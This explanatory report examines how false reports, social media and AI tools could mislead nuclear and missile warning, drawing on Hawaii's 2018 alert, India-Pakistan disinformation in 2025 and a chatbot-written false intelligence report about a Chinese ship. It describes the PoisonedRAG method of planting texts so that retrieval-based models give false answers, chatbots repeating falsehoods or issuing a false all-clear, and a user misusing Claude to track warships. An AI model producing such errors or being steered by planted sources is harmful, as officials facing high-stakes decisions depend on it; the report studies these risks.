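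Social media is not on that list of inputs. It could still get in indirectly, because an analyst may base a classified report partly on a post. Software that took in the report would also take in the post's claim, which would now carry a security classification. The Defense Innovation Unit has anticipated part of this problem by requiring the software to show its reasoning, attach confidence scores and record where data came from. But it also wants outputs that can go straight to automated command systems, and it allows for some workflows without an analyst. In those workflows, nobody could read the record of sources before the software acted. These are requirements for software the Pentagon wants to buy, and they don't show what any warning centre uses today.

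General-purpose AI tools are arriving faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. In July 2026 Agile Defense won a $100 million agreement to supply its Workforce AI platform, training and technical support teams to NORAD and US Northern Command, according to *Agile Defense Lands $100M OTA for Workforce AI Tool* (Jamison, 2026). Workforce AI looks like an office tool rather than part of the warning system, but a chatbot used in a NORAD office can affect an intelligence report even if it isn't connected to a radar.

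Other countries use AI on public data to track American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, said it had located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft by cross-checking ship and flight data for a few days in early 2026. The firm also claims to have tracked exchanges between B-52 bombers, a type that can carry nuclear weapons, on patrol near Venezuela. US officials and former analysts doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate stealth communications, and Jing'an did not answer the newspaper's questions. Its claims about ships are easier to believe, because most large ships and many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio.

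An Iran-linked user tried something similar with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the user built a program to identify and track naval positions from public information, and compiled a list of websites that expose naval movements. Anthropic said it had disrupted the work.

Neither case has a publicly known link to missile warning. Both show that a government, a company or an individual can now turn scattered public data into what looks like an intelligence picture. That picture can be wrong, because crews can switch off their transponders or broadcast false positions, and anyone can post a false sighting on a website. If Chinese officers used a product like Jing'an's to judge whether American bombers were gathering for an attack, false public data could affect that judgement even if no officer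 used social media.

### Can posts work as a sensor?

In 2011, Paul Earle and colleagues at the US Geological Survey described a program that detected earthquakes from tweets alone. It counted tweets containing the word "earthquake" and registered an earthquake when their average rate over a short recent period rose far enough above the average over a longer one. Seismologists use the same method to pick out an earthquake in the signal from a seismometer.

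Over five months, the program detected 48 earthquakes around the world and raised two false alarms. About three-quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the start of the earthquake, considerably faster than seismic detection in regions with few seismometers. But the Geological Survey's catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes in the same period, so the program missed more than 99% of them, mostly because too few people had felt them. The tweets also couldn't give an accurate location or magnitude, so seismologists still needed instruments to determine these.

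Two false alarms in fifty is a very good record for earthquakes. For nuclear attacks it would be a terrible one. Two in five months is about five a year:

2 × 12 / 5 = 4.8

The earthquake program made nearly ten correct detections a month, so its alerts were usually right. Because no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, a launch detector with the same rate of false alarms would have raised about five alarms a year, all of them false.

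Posts about a missile launch would also be worse evidence than posts about an earthquake. People who tweet about an earthquake have usually felt it themselves, so their reports are independent, and hardly anyone gains by inventing one. Few people are close enough to a missile base to see a launch, so most posts about one would come from people repeating others. A program that only counts posts would also be easy to trigger deliberately, since a few hundred automated accounts can produce a sudden peak.

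Technology for Global Security preferred a different kind of earthquake warning, which uses the motion sensors in people's phones. It relies entirely on physical measurements, so a hoaxer cannot trigger it with a false post. Workshop participants also heard about Hala Systems, which observed aircraft over Syria, predicted where they would bomb and sent warnings to civilians through Telegram and Facebook. The evidence for those warnings did not come from social media. A government could likewise use social media to warn the public during a missile scare without using posts in its own assessment.

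### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear-weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

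The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had asked an AI chatbot about the ship using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. According to Schuler, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the report look like any other.

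The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials checked the report more closely, found that the analyst had used a chatbot which had got the cargo wrong, and called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

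The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was going. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. None of the accounts names the chatbot or explains how it produced the claim about nuclear components. The remark about almost starting a war is one anonymous person's opinion, though boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous.

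The chatbot made the error, and a person then failed to check its output. No account suggests that anyone had planted false information. The chatbot used open-source information, but nobody has said that this included social-media posts.

The case is a poor guide to how a warning centre would handle a report of a launch. Satellites cannot detect what is inside a ship's containers, but their data would quickly show that a chatbot's report of a missile launch was false. The officials also had time to recheck the evidence, whereas a warning team has only minutes.

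The ship case more closely resembles strategic warning. Suppose an analyst used a chatbot in the same way and produced a report that a rival's mobile launchers had left their bases with nuclear warheads. That report would also be alarming, based partly on secret material, written in the usual format and difficult to check from a distance. Officials in the ship case found the error while preparing to send armed people aboard, a step that makes people ask how good the intelligence is. A decision to watch a country more closely, or to raise readiness slightly, might not get the same scrutiny.

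There may be more such reports. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to speed up military use of AI. The memo announcing it referred to giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Schuler adds that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The memo appears to cover warning-centre staff too, but no public evidence shows them using a chatbot to assess an alarm.

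### How software could pass on a false report

The news coverage of the Chinese ship shows how copies can look like confirmation. Within about a day, a shipping website, a technology forum and newspapers in Singapore and Jerusalem had all published the story, and all of them relied on CNN. A program that counted publications would find five reports, although there was really only one, based on four anonymous people. Copies on social media are harder to sort out because users crop a video, film it off another screen or translate its caption, and the result looks like the work of a new witness. Such copies add almost nothing to the evidence, but software can recognise that only if it can trace them to the same original.

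Details also changed in the retelling. CNN reported that officials discovered that AI had helped produce the analyst's report, while The Jerusalem Post wrote that the analyst discovered this. People introduced this error within hours, probably with the original article in front of them. A language model that summarises other summaries can make the same kind of mistake, and its reader may not have the original to check it against.

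Source labels can get lost in the same process. An analyst might write that "unconfirmed local posts describe launchers on the road". A colleague's daily summary might shorten this to "reports of launcher movement", and a program might then combine that phrase with a genuine radio intercept from the same region. An officer reading the result would see two sources that agree, without knowing that one was a stranger's post. The ship report was hard to judge for roughly the same reason, because the chatbot had mixed public and secret material before anyone wrote the report. Some agencies label AI output. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, adds a disclosure when a machine has generated the content of a report. The disclosure doesn't necessarily show where each fact came from.

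A language model can also add details that no source contained. For example, it might summarise a post showing a long vehicle under a tarpaulin as a sighting of a mobile launcher. It can also give false reassurance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly said that tsunami alerts had been cancelled. A warning officer who received a mistaken all-clear might stop looking at a real threat, though the satellites and radars would continue to report it.

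A larger volume of false material makes all of these errors more likely. Herb Lin, a security analyst writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), expects AI to amplify disinformation, overload analysts and shorten the time they have to decide. This is a forecast based on hypothetical scenarios. It implies that as false material increases, intelligence agencies will have a greater need for software to sort through it, and their analysts will see fewer of the originals.

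### How easily do false sources mislead language models?

Researchers have measured how often planted texts mislead non-military software. In *PoisonedRAG*, presented at a computer-security conference in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the most relevant ones to a language model, which then writes an answer. For each question, they chose a false answer, wrote five short texts supporting it, and added them to a collection of millions of documents. The systems then gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

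The millions of genuine documents in the collection did not help much, because the model received only the few that best matched the question, and the researchers had written their planted documents to match it. A question about missile launchers could be even easier to attack. An intelligence database might hold thousands of documents about a country's missile forces but none about whether a particular brigade left its base this morning. Five false posts about that brigade could then be the closest matches, even if nobody had designed them to fool a search program.

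NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2025 by asking about false claims then in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. One reason was that they had begun to search the web and had stopped declining to answer, with the share of questions declined falling from 31% to zero. A warning centre would be much safer using a program that indicates when it has too little information than one that always gives an answer.

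The models in both tests are now out of date, and newer ones may be better at detecting a planted text. But if the only information about a road is false, even a more capable model cannot determine what is on the road. It can point out that the evidence is weak, which is useful if the person reading its answer takes notice.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dumbacher writes that people with an average level of familiarity with AI tend to defer to it, even on questions of national security, but she gives no figures. A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers on military technology, gives her claim some support. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a simulated military task, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People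 who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

Training does not remove the problem, although a warning officer has far more of it than these members of the public did. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate mistakes in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received unaltered advice. All the doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, or twelve and a half minutes each, about four times as long as a warning team has to report its confidence after detecting a launch.

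It is hard to say how far this applies to missile warning. Doctors usually see patients who are ill, whereas warning officers see false indications all the time and have never seen a real nuclear attack. That experience should make them sceptical, as it evidently did in June 1980, when officers who saw missiles on their screens checked the sensors within minutes.

Better software could gradually weaken this habit. Agahi describes a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Because these tools work on physical measurements, a post cannot mislead them, and they could remove many of the ambiguous signals that make a false post dangerous. But officers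 who saw fewer false alarms would get less practice in doubting them, and might be quicker to believe the few that remained.

Dumbacher points out that there has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so developers would have to train detection software on missile tests, space-tracking data and invented examples. They can measure how often the software mistakes a test launch or a satellite for an attack, but not how it would perform in a real crisis, with missiles in the air and thousands of people posting about them, because no such data exist.

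## What happened when false alarms spread in 2016 to 2018?

Five false reports of nuclear or missile danger made international news between December 2016 and January 2018. Two of them, a fabricated article about Israel and a fake evacuation order in South Korea, were deliberate. The other three, in Guam, Hawaii and Japan, were mistakes made with alert systems. The Hawaii missile alert is by far the best documented, because the state and several federal bodies investigated it and published their findings. None of the others had a comparable public inquiry. The last four of the five incidents helped prompt the workshop of October 2018.

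### A fake threat from Israel

According to NDTV, the website AWDNews published a false article on 20 December 2016 claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. A reader could have recognised the article as fake in a minute or two. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the defence ministry in May, as IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* pointed out. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) noted that the article's first paragraph contradicted its headline.

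Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, believed the article and tweeted on 23 December that his Israeli counterpart was threatening nuclear retaliation, adding, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Ya'alon had never made the statement attributed to him, according to The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel*. The denial came about four days after the article. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences*. Some later accounts misdate the incident, including CSIS's *Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation and Impacts to the American Public*, which places it in 2020.

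This is the only one of the five cases in which a senior official of a nuclear-armed state is known to have believed the false report. Asif belonged to the committee that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, although the prime minister chairs it. There is no public sign that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces. The article described a threat rather than an attack, so nobody had to decide how to respond within minutes.

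Asif's reply was arguably more dangerous than the article. The article was made up and appeared on an obscure website, but the tweet was a genuine reminder from a minister that Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and an Israeli official who had never heard of AWDNews would not have known what provoked it. Israel could deny the quotation without departing from its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Denial was harder in August 2016, when the news site Euractiv published a false story that the United States had moved its nuclear bombs from Turkey to Romania, and Russia's Sputnik agency repeated it in several articles. Meyer writes that official secrecy hindered a clear answer, and that the false story still came first in a Google search, above the denials.

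### Guam and South Korea

In August 2017 North Korea threatened to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, a US territory with large military bases. A few days later, just after midnight on 15 August, radio stations on the island broadcast a "civil danger warning", a standard US Emergency Alert System code. The island's homeland security office blamed human error during an unauthorised test. The code does not specify a missile, but residents who had been following the news could easily have assumed it meant one, and the UPI headline that Hayes cites describes residents as "unnerved". No American forces are known to have reacted.

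Errors like this are older than social media. Hayes mentions false attack warnings on the radio in St. Louis in 1971 and 1991, one of them the work of an insider. But a frightened listener can now pass the warning on to people in other countries before the station corrects it.

The following month, American military families and staff in South Korea received fake text and Facebook messages saying that a real evacuation of noncombatants had begun. The order looked plausible because the US military has a plan for such an evacuation and regularly rehearses it. US Forces Korea, the American command there, posted a denial, apparently on the same day, and counterintelligence officers began investigating. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the sender, who could have been a prankster or a hostile intelligence service testing how families would respond. No mass departure followed, which suggests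 that most recipients either doubted the order or saw the denial in time.

### How Hawaii sent its alert

Hawaii was the only US state that had prepared to send its own missile alerts. It began planning in 2017 because of North Korea's missile tests. Major General Arthur Logan, who oversaw the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, told senators in April 2018 that a missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to arrive. He said the military would need about five of those minutes to work out where it was going, which left the state about 15. He also admitted that the agency had started "flying the plane" before it had finished the plan (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, hearing transcript, 2025).

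On the morning of 13 January 2018, the night supervisor ran an unannounced drill while the day shift was taking over. The supervisor telephoned the warning centre and played a recording that imitated a call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters in Hawaii responsible for the Asia-Pacific region. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the phrase for a real attack, "this is not a drill". The day supervisor, who had assumed the drill was for the night shift, was not in the room.

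In *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018), Hawaii's official investigation, retired Brigadier General Bruce Oliveira reports that the computer menu offered a "test missile alert", which would go only to the agency, and a "missile alert", which would go to the public. One warning officer chose the second and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt, and nobody else had to approve it.

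The agency's statement that afternoon blamed human error and ruled out hacking, which suggested that someone had clicked the wrong option. Later inquiries reported a more worrying explanation from the officer, who said he had not heard the word "exercise" and had believed that a missile was coming. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, accepted his account in its final report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Oliveira found that everyone else in the room had heard the word clearly, and that the same officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. He also blamed poor software design and weak management. The staff had practised the checklist successfully 26 times, but it contained no step for correcting a false alert.

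The alert went out at 8:07. Phones displayed "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii", with an instruction to take shelter. The radio and television version was longer and falsely claimed that Pacific Command had detected the threat, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018). Most stations' equipment forwarded the alert within seconds, and broadcasters and phone companies had no discretion to question it. About 1.4 million residents and nearly 200,000 visitors were in the state, though some phones never received the message. Chris Leonard, who runs five radio stations on Hawaii Island, watched cars pull off the road in front of him as his stations played the warning.

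### Who knew, and when

The people who sent the alert knew almost immediately that it was false. The times below come mainly from Oliveira and from *Statement of Admiral Harry B. Harris Jr* (Harris, 2018), the written testimony of Pacific Command's commander.

| Time | Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | 0 | The warning centre tells its first caller that the alert is false |
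| 8:09 | 2 | The centre tells the counties by hotline; the governor learns of the error |
| 8:10 | 3 | Pacific Command confirms to Logan that there has been no launch |
| 8:13 | 6 | The state cancels the alert, which stops it reaching more phones but sends no correction |
| 8:19 | 12 | The broadcaster Hawaii News Now sends a correction through its phone app |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency tweets that there is no threat |
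| 8:23 | 16 | Pacific Command emails the press that it has detected no missile |
| 8:25 | 18 | The Navy radios ships in port that the alarm is false |
| 8:45 | 38 | The state sends a correction to phones, radio and television |

By Logan's figures, a real missile would have landed about 15 minutes after the alert, at around 8:22. The agency's first tweet came two minutes before that time, and the formal correction came 23 minutes after it.

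Oliveira blamed part of the delay on a mistaken belief that the state had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before sending a correction. Staff later told the inspector general that they knew they did not need permission but wanted advice on which type of message to send. Neither version explains the first half of the delay, since nobody tried to call FEMA until 8:26. The state agency had no correction ready to send and had never practised sending one.

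Pacific Command's operations centre received neither the false alert nor its cancellation because, Harris testified, it could not receive text messages. It learned of the alert when people asked whether it was true. The centre had better evidence than the alert to answer them, and its first confirmation took three minutes.

After the incident, Pacific Command arranged for the operations centre to receive the state's alerts by email, and they now appear on the duty officers' unclassified screens. This should let officers deny a false alert sooner. However, a false alert sent by a state employee by mistake, or by someone who has broken into the state's system, would also reach military officers within seconds as an official warning. The same reforms added the state agency to the command's secure conference call on missile launches. This seems the safer measure because it carries information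 from people with sensors to a state agency that has none.

### The sirens at Pearl Harbor

After seeing the alert on his phone, one military command duty officer did set off the sirens at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam and at a naval communications station in Wahiawa. Representative Colleen Hanabusa told the hearing that workers at Pearl Harbor ran or drove off the base.

The rules required the officer to check with another duty officer first, and he did not. Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey, Pacific Command's director of operations, conceded that this was the wrong decision but was reluctant to condemn it. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Congressional Delegation Wants Feds To Take Over Missile Alerts* (2018) quotes him as saying "I can't squash initiative", because he needed it when events did not go by the book. Piercey also told the hearing that he would normally treat an alert from the state as an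 indicator of a missile attack.

That is a reasonable position, since in a real attack the state would be passing on what the military had told it. But an officer who does not know where a message came from can then treat it as evidence even when there is no sensor data behind it. The officer had been told, in effect, that his own command had detected a missile, at least if he had also heard the radio version. The sirens may then have persuaded other people. One television station displayed a banner reading "PACOM (Pacific Command) confirms". Hanabusa thought this happened because the sirens had gone off, though the station may have been repeating the broadcast alert. Either way, viewers saw what looked like separate military confirmation of a warning that one person had sent from a state computer.

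Sirens protect people and do not launch weapons, so sounding them by mistake did fairly little harm. An officer deciding whether to sound them has good reason to accept weaker evidence than one deciding whether to report a nuclear attack.

### Social media in Hawaii

The alert system reached most phones in Hawaii directly, so social media did little to start the panic. Users posted photographs of the warning, so people elsewhere who had not received it could see it. Residents also went online to check whether it was true. CSIS lists this search for information as a common reaction and points out that it would be risky in a real attack, when people would have only minutes to take shelter.

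Social media did more to correct the error. The earliest public denial in Oliveira's timeline is an agency employee's post on a personal Facebook page at 8:13, seven minutes before the agency's own tweet. Miller writes in *Live Tweeting Nuclear War* that many residents first learned the truth from a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress from Hawaii. Phone lines were so busy that Logan could not reach the warning centre again after one successful call.

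Officials were slower to post than they needed to be. Governor David Ige knew about the error within two minutes but posted nothing until 8:24, because he did not know his Twitter password, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The agency's tweet went directly only to its followers.

For 38 minutes, the official channel carried the false report while the true one circulated on social media. A warning centre that ignored every post and trusted every government alert would have accepted the false report and missed the true one. Residents were lucky that the early posts were right, because a tweet was not inherently more reliable than the alert, and someone who wanted to prolong the panic could have posted a false confirmation just as quickly.

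### Japan, three days later

On 16 January 2018 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, sent a news alert that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile and that people should take shelter. North Korean missiles had flown over Japan twice in the previous five months, so the alert was plausible. An employee had made a mistake operating the equipment for news flashes. NHK corrected the alert after about five minutes and apologised.

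NHK could send the correction itself, through the same channel as the alert. Viewers could also compare the alert with the Japanese government's separate missile warning system, which had issued no warning. No military force is known to have responded.

### How might North Korea have read these events?

North Korean officers could also have been following the false alarm in Hawaii, though American accounts concentrate on the frightened public. The officers knew that their country had not fired anything. Hayes thought that reports of a North Korean attack on the United States might puzzle Pyongyang's leaders and make them suspect a deception campaign. A suspicious analyst might have wondered whether the Americans were inventing an attack to justify one of their own. The sirens at Pearl Harbor, if word of them reached Pyongyang, would have fitted that suspicion.

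However, the agency denied the alert on Twitter after 13 minutes, Pacific Command denied it after 16, and no bombers or ships set out to retaliate. The alert also came at a relatively calm moment, four days after North and South Korea had held their first high-level talks in two years. The same alert would have been harder to dismiss in August 2017, when the American and North Korean leaders were exchanging threats.

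The fake evacuation order came in a tense month, when North Korea could more easily have mistaken it for preparation for a strike. But moving thousands of families takes days and fills airports, and anyone watching Seoul could have seen that nobody was leaving. A fake order is most dangerous when its first recipients believe it. If many families had obeyed this one, their departure would have been real evidence of an evacuation, and the American denial might have looked like an attempt to hide it.

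All of this is conjecture. There is no public evidence that North Korea raised its alert level in response to either event, or that its warning staff discussed either one.

### How far up did the false reports go?

The Pakistani minister is the clearest case of a national decision-maker believing a false report. In Hawaii, the governor and the general in charge of the emergency agency heard about the alert within minutes, but learned at about the same time that it was false. The duty officer who sounded the sirens had authority over a base but not over nuclear weapons. In South Korea and Japan, the only officials known to have acted were those who issued the corrections.

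None of the five false alarms is known to have reached a nuclear assessment centre as evidence of an attack. This is mildly reassuring, although the Hawaii inquiries were about public alerts and had no reason to cover how NORAD or its Russian and Chinese counterparts interpreted the incident. Governments also keep such records secret for a long time, and many of the documents on the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 took decades to come out.

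The sensors also happened to be quiet, or at least nobody has reported otherwise. At the illustrative rate used earlier, of 150 worrying satellite indications a year lasting 3.5 minutes each, the chance that one would overlap with Hawaii's 38 minutes is roughly:

150 × (38 + 3.5) / 525,600 ≈ 0.012

That is about one in 84, and most such indications would not have suggested a missile flying from North Korea to Hawaii. If one had, officers would have had a satellite signal, an official public warning and sirens at a naval base that all seemed to agree, and they would have needed to find out quickly that the warning and the sirens both came from a single mistaken click.

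## What did false strike reports do in the conflicts of 2022 to 2026?

No missiles were in the air when the false alarms of 2017 and 2018 went out in Guam, Hawaii and Japan. In the conflicts since 2022, false reports have spread alongside real strikes, which makes them harder to dismiss. There is no public evidence that any of them led a government to change its nuclear alert level or move its forces, but some affected what ministers and armies said in public.

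### Four days in May 2025

The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is the closest there has been to a real test. Each country has about 170 nuclear warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

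The fullest count of false posts is *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington. The researchers collected 1,200 posts across several platforms. Of the 437 they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts, a status that X sells. Only one in six of the 437 posts (73) carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. The researchers took their search terms from fact-checkers' reports, so the sample over-represents claims already identified as false and does not measure what share of all posts about the conflict was false.

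The table gives the reach of six false posts. The stadium figures come from Khan and colleagues, and the rest from ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of X by a British research group.

| False claim | Who posted it | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| India has reduced Karachi port to ashes | A Hindu nationalist account | 2 million | None |
| Video of the port burning (really a plane crash in Philadelphia) | Another X user | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
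| Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins (AI image) | An Indian user | 9.6 million | None |
| Pakistan's military spokesman admits losing two jets (AI video) | A verified account | 824,800 | None |
| Montage threatening a Pakistani reply (included video-game footage) | A Pakistani government account | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| A newly crashed Indian Rafale jet (really another type, photographed in 2024) | A self-described Pakistani journalist | 611,300 | Within 10 minutes, later removed |

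Views count how often X displayed a post, and many of the people who saw these six presumably scrolled past or didn't believe them.

The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with 462,700 followers, openly told them to spread any news that hurt Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury any that hurt India. During the fighting, Pakistan lifted a long ban on X, which media in both countries described as a way to answer Indian claims, according to Khan and colleagues at CSOH. Lifting the ban is one of the few government decisions that anyone has publicly linked to the online contest, and it concerned a website, not the armed forces.

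The Karachi claim shows how other sources can seem to confirm a false strike report. It appeared on the evening of 8 May, British time. Other users added the Philadelphia video and old photographs of an Indian aircraft carrier. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port based on such posts. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a post that used a picture of a 2023 naval drill. On 9 May the port's own account announced "heavy damage following a strike by India", a post the port later blamed on hackers. A foreign analyst looking for a second source would have found television reports, a minister's post and an announcement that appeared to come from the port.

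Pakistan's commanders did not need those sources, because they could ask someone at the harbour. In most of the false strike reports, as in this one, people invented victories for their own side. Pakistani accounts did the same, passing off the 2020 explosion in Beirut as a Pakistani missile strike, according to NDTV, and a wildfire in Chile as burning military installations in Amritsar, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reported that the BBC's fact-checkers had found a clip with 600,000 views that supposedly showed Pakistan blowing up an Indian brigade headquarters.

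A false boast of having struck the enemy is much less likely to cause a mistaken warning than a false report that the enemy has launched missiles or is about to. This is because the country that would have reason to retaliate is the one that can check most quickly whether anything was hit. The boast can still do harm by convincing the public that their side is winning, which makes it harder for their government to stop fighting.

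False reports of attacks by the other side were also common. Several Indian channels reported that terrorists from Pakistan had carried out a suicide bombing in Rajouri, but the Indian authorities never confirmed it. The Indian government's press office, PIB, published more than twenty rebuttals, including rebuttals of reported explosions at an air force base in Jammu and a reported attack on a port in Gujarat. These reports concerned conventional attacks on places that Indian officials could reach by phone.

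Corrections came fast by the standards of journalism, but even a correction within a day would be far too late for a warning team with three minutes. The video of the Pakistani spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared on 8 May. The same day, an open-source account said it seemed to have been altered with AI, as The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* noted. By the following afternoon, an Indian fact-checker had reached the same conclusion with help from Hany Farid, a forensic expert at Berkeley (Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). Agreement between fact-checkers in two countries at war is good evidence that the video was altered.

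Official secrecy made claims harder to check. India did not confirm losing any fighter jets until June, so nobody could settle the many claims about downed aircraft at the time. X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, which in one case answered that "both sides' conflicting narratives make the situation complex". The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that, more than two weeks after the ceasefire, false information still made it hard to tell what had happened.

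### The recording of a nuclear alert

Some accounts of the crisis describe a fake audio recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), a Modern Diplomacy essay by a doctoral student in Islamabad, says that people shared it widely in the hours after India struck Nur Khan air base on 10 May. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) repeated the claim two months later.

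There is very little evidence for this recording. Neither author names the commander or the account that posted it, or says how many people heard it. Dawn's *National security issue* (2025), an opinion piece published before either author's piece, lists fake combat footage, doctored satellite images and deepfake videos from the same morning, but no recording. ISD's study of X covers that day and does not mention one, and no fact-checker seems to have examined it. People may have shared it in private WhatsApp groups, which researchers cannot see, or it may never have existed. The made-up satellite images are only slightly better documented. Three pieces mention them, but none describes a particular image or identifies its maker.

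Pakistan's military made a genuine announcement that morning that was almost as alarming, saying that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had believed the fake article about Israel in 2016, then told a television channel that no meeting had taken place or was scheduled, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. It is not publicly known whether the military had announced a real plan, changed its mind or meant the announcement as a warning to India. Listeners in Delhi or Washington had two contradictory official statements about nuclear command. If someone did release a fake recording that day, it would have fitted the first statement, and the second would not have been enough to disprove it.

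A well-documented fake of this kind appeared six months later, in November 2025, when a video circulated in which India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, seemed to threaten Pakistan with nuclear attack. Alam (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that someone had added AI-generated audio to it. By then the Indian fact-checking site BOOM had published more than 30 checks of synthetic media since the May fighting. According to BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*, X's data placed a cluster of the accounts responsible in Pakistan, and India's service chiefs were regular targets. The two armies were not fighting when the Dwivedi video appeared, and there is no sign that Pakistan's forces reacted to it.

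### Rumours about Kirana Hills

On the night of 9 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha. Kirana Hills, which many people believe is a nuclear storage site, is about eight kilometres away. On 11 May India's air force named Sargodha among its targets, and social-media users then began claiming that it had hit Kirana Hills too.

Three earthquakes in Pakistan within three days helped the rumour spread. The third, of magnitude 4.6, came at 1.26 pm Indian time on 12 May, and users wrote of "unusual activity". India's seismology centre replied that the earthquake had started near a known fault, according to The Week's *Epicentre of Pak earthquake near geological faultline* (2025). By about eight that evening, Rediff's *Nuke tests behind multiple quakes in Pak?* (2025) had reported this explanation under a headline that repeated the rumour.

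The Indian air force denied the strike the same day. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, its director general of air operations, said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." Around midnight, several large Indian accounts posted near-identical claims that a radiation leak had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan, and attached hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic. CSOH took the timing as a sign of coordination.

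By 13 May users were sharing a memo in which the Pakistani government appeared to confirm the leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* found that the memo misspelled "confidential", gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours" and came from an agency with no public record. Other users presented footage from Yemen as a missile strike beside Pakistan's nuclear command headquarters, according to Factly's *Video clips of an Israeli attack in Yemen are falsely shared*. Users also shared old photographs from Kazakhstan as pictures of American inspectors at Kirana Hills, according to BOOM.

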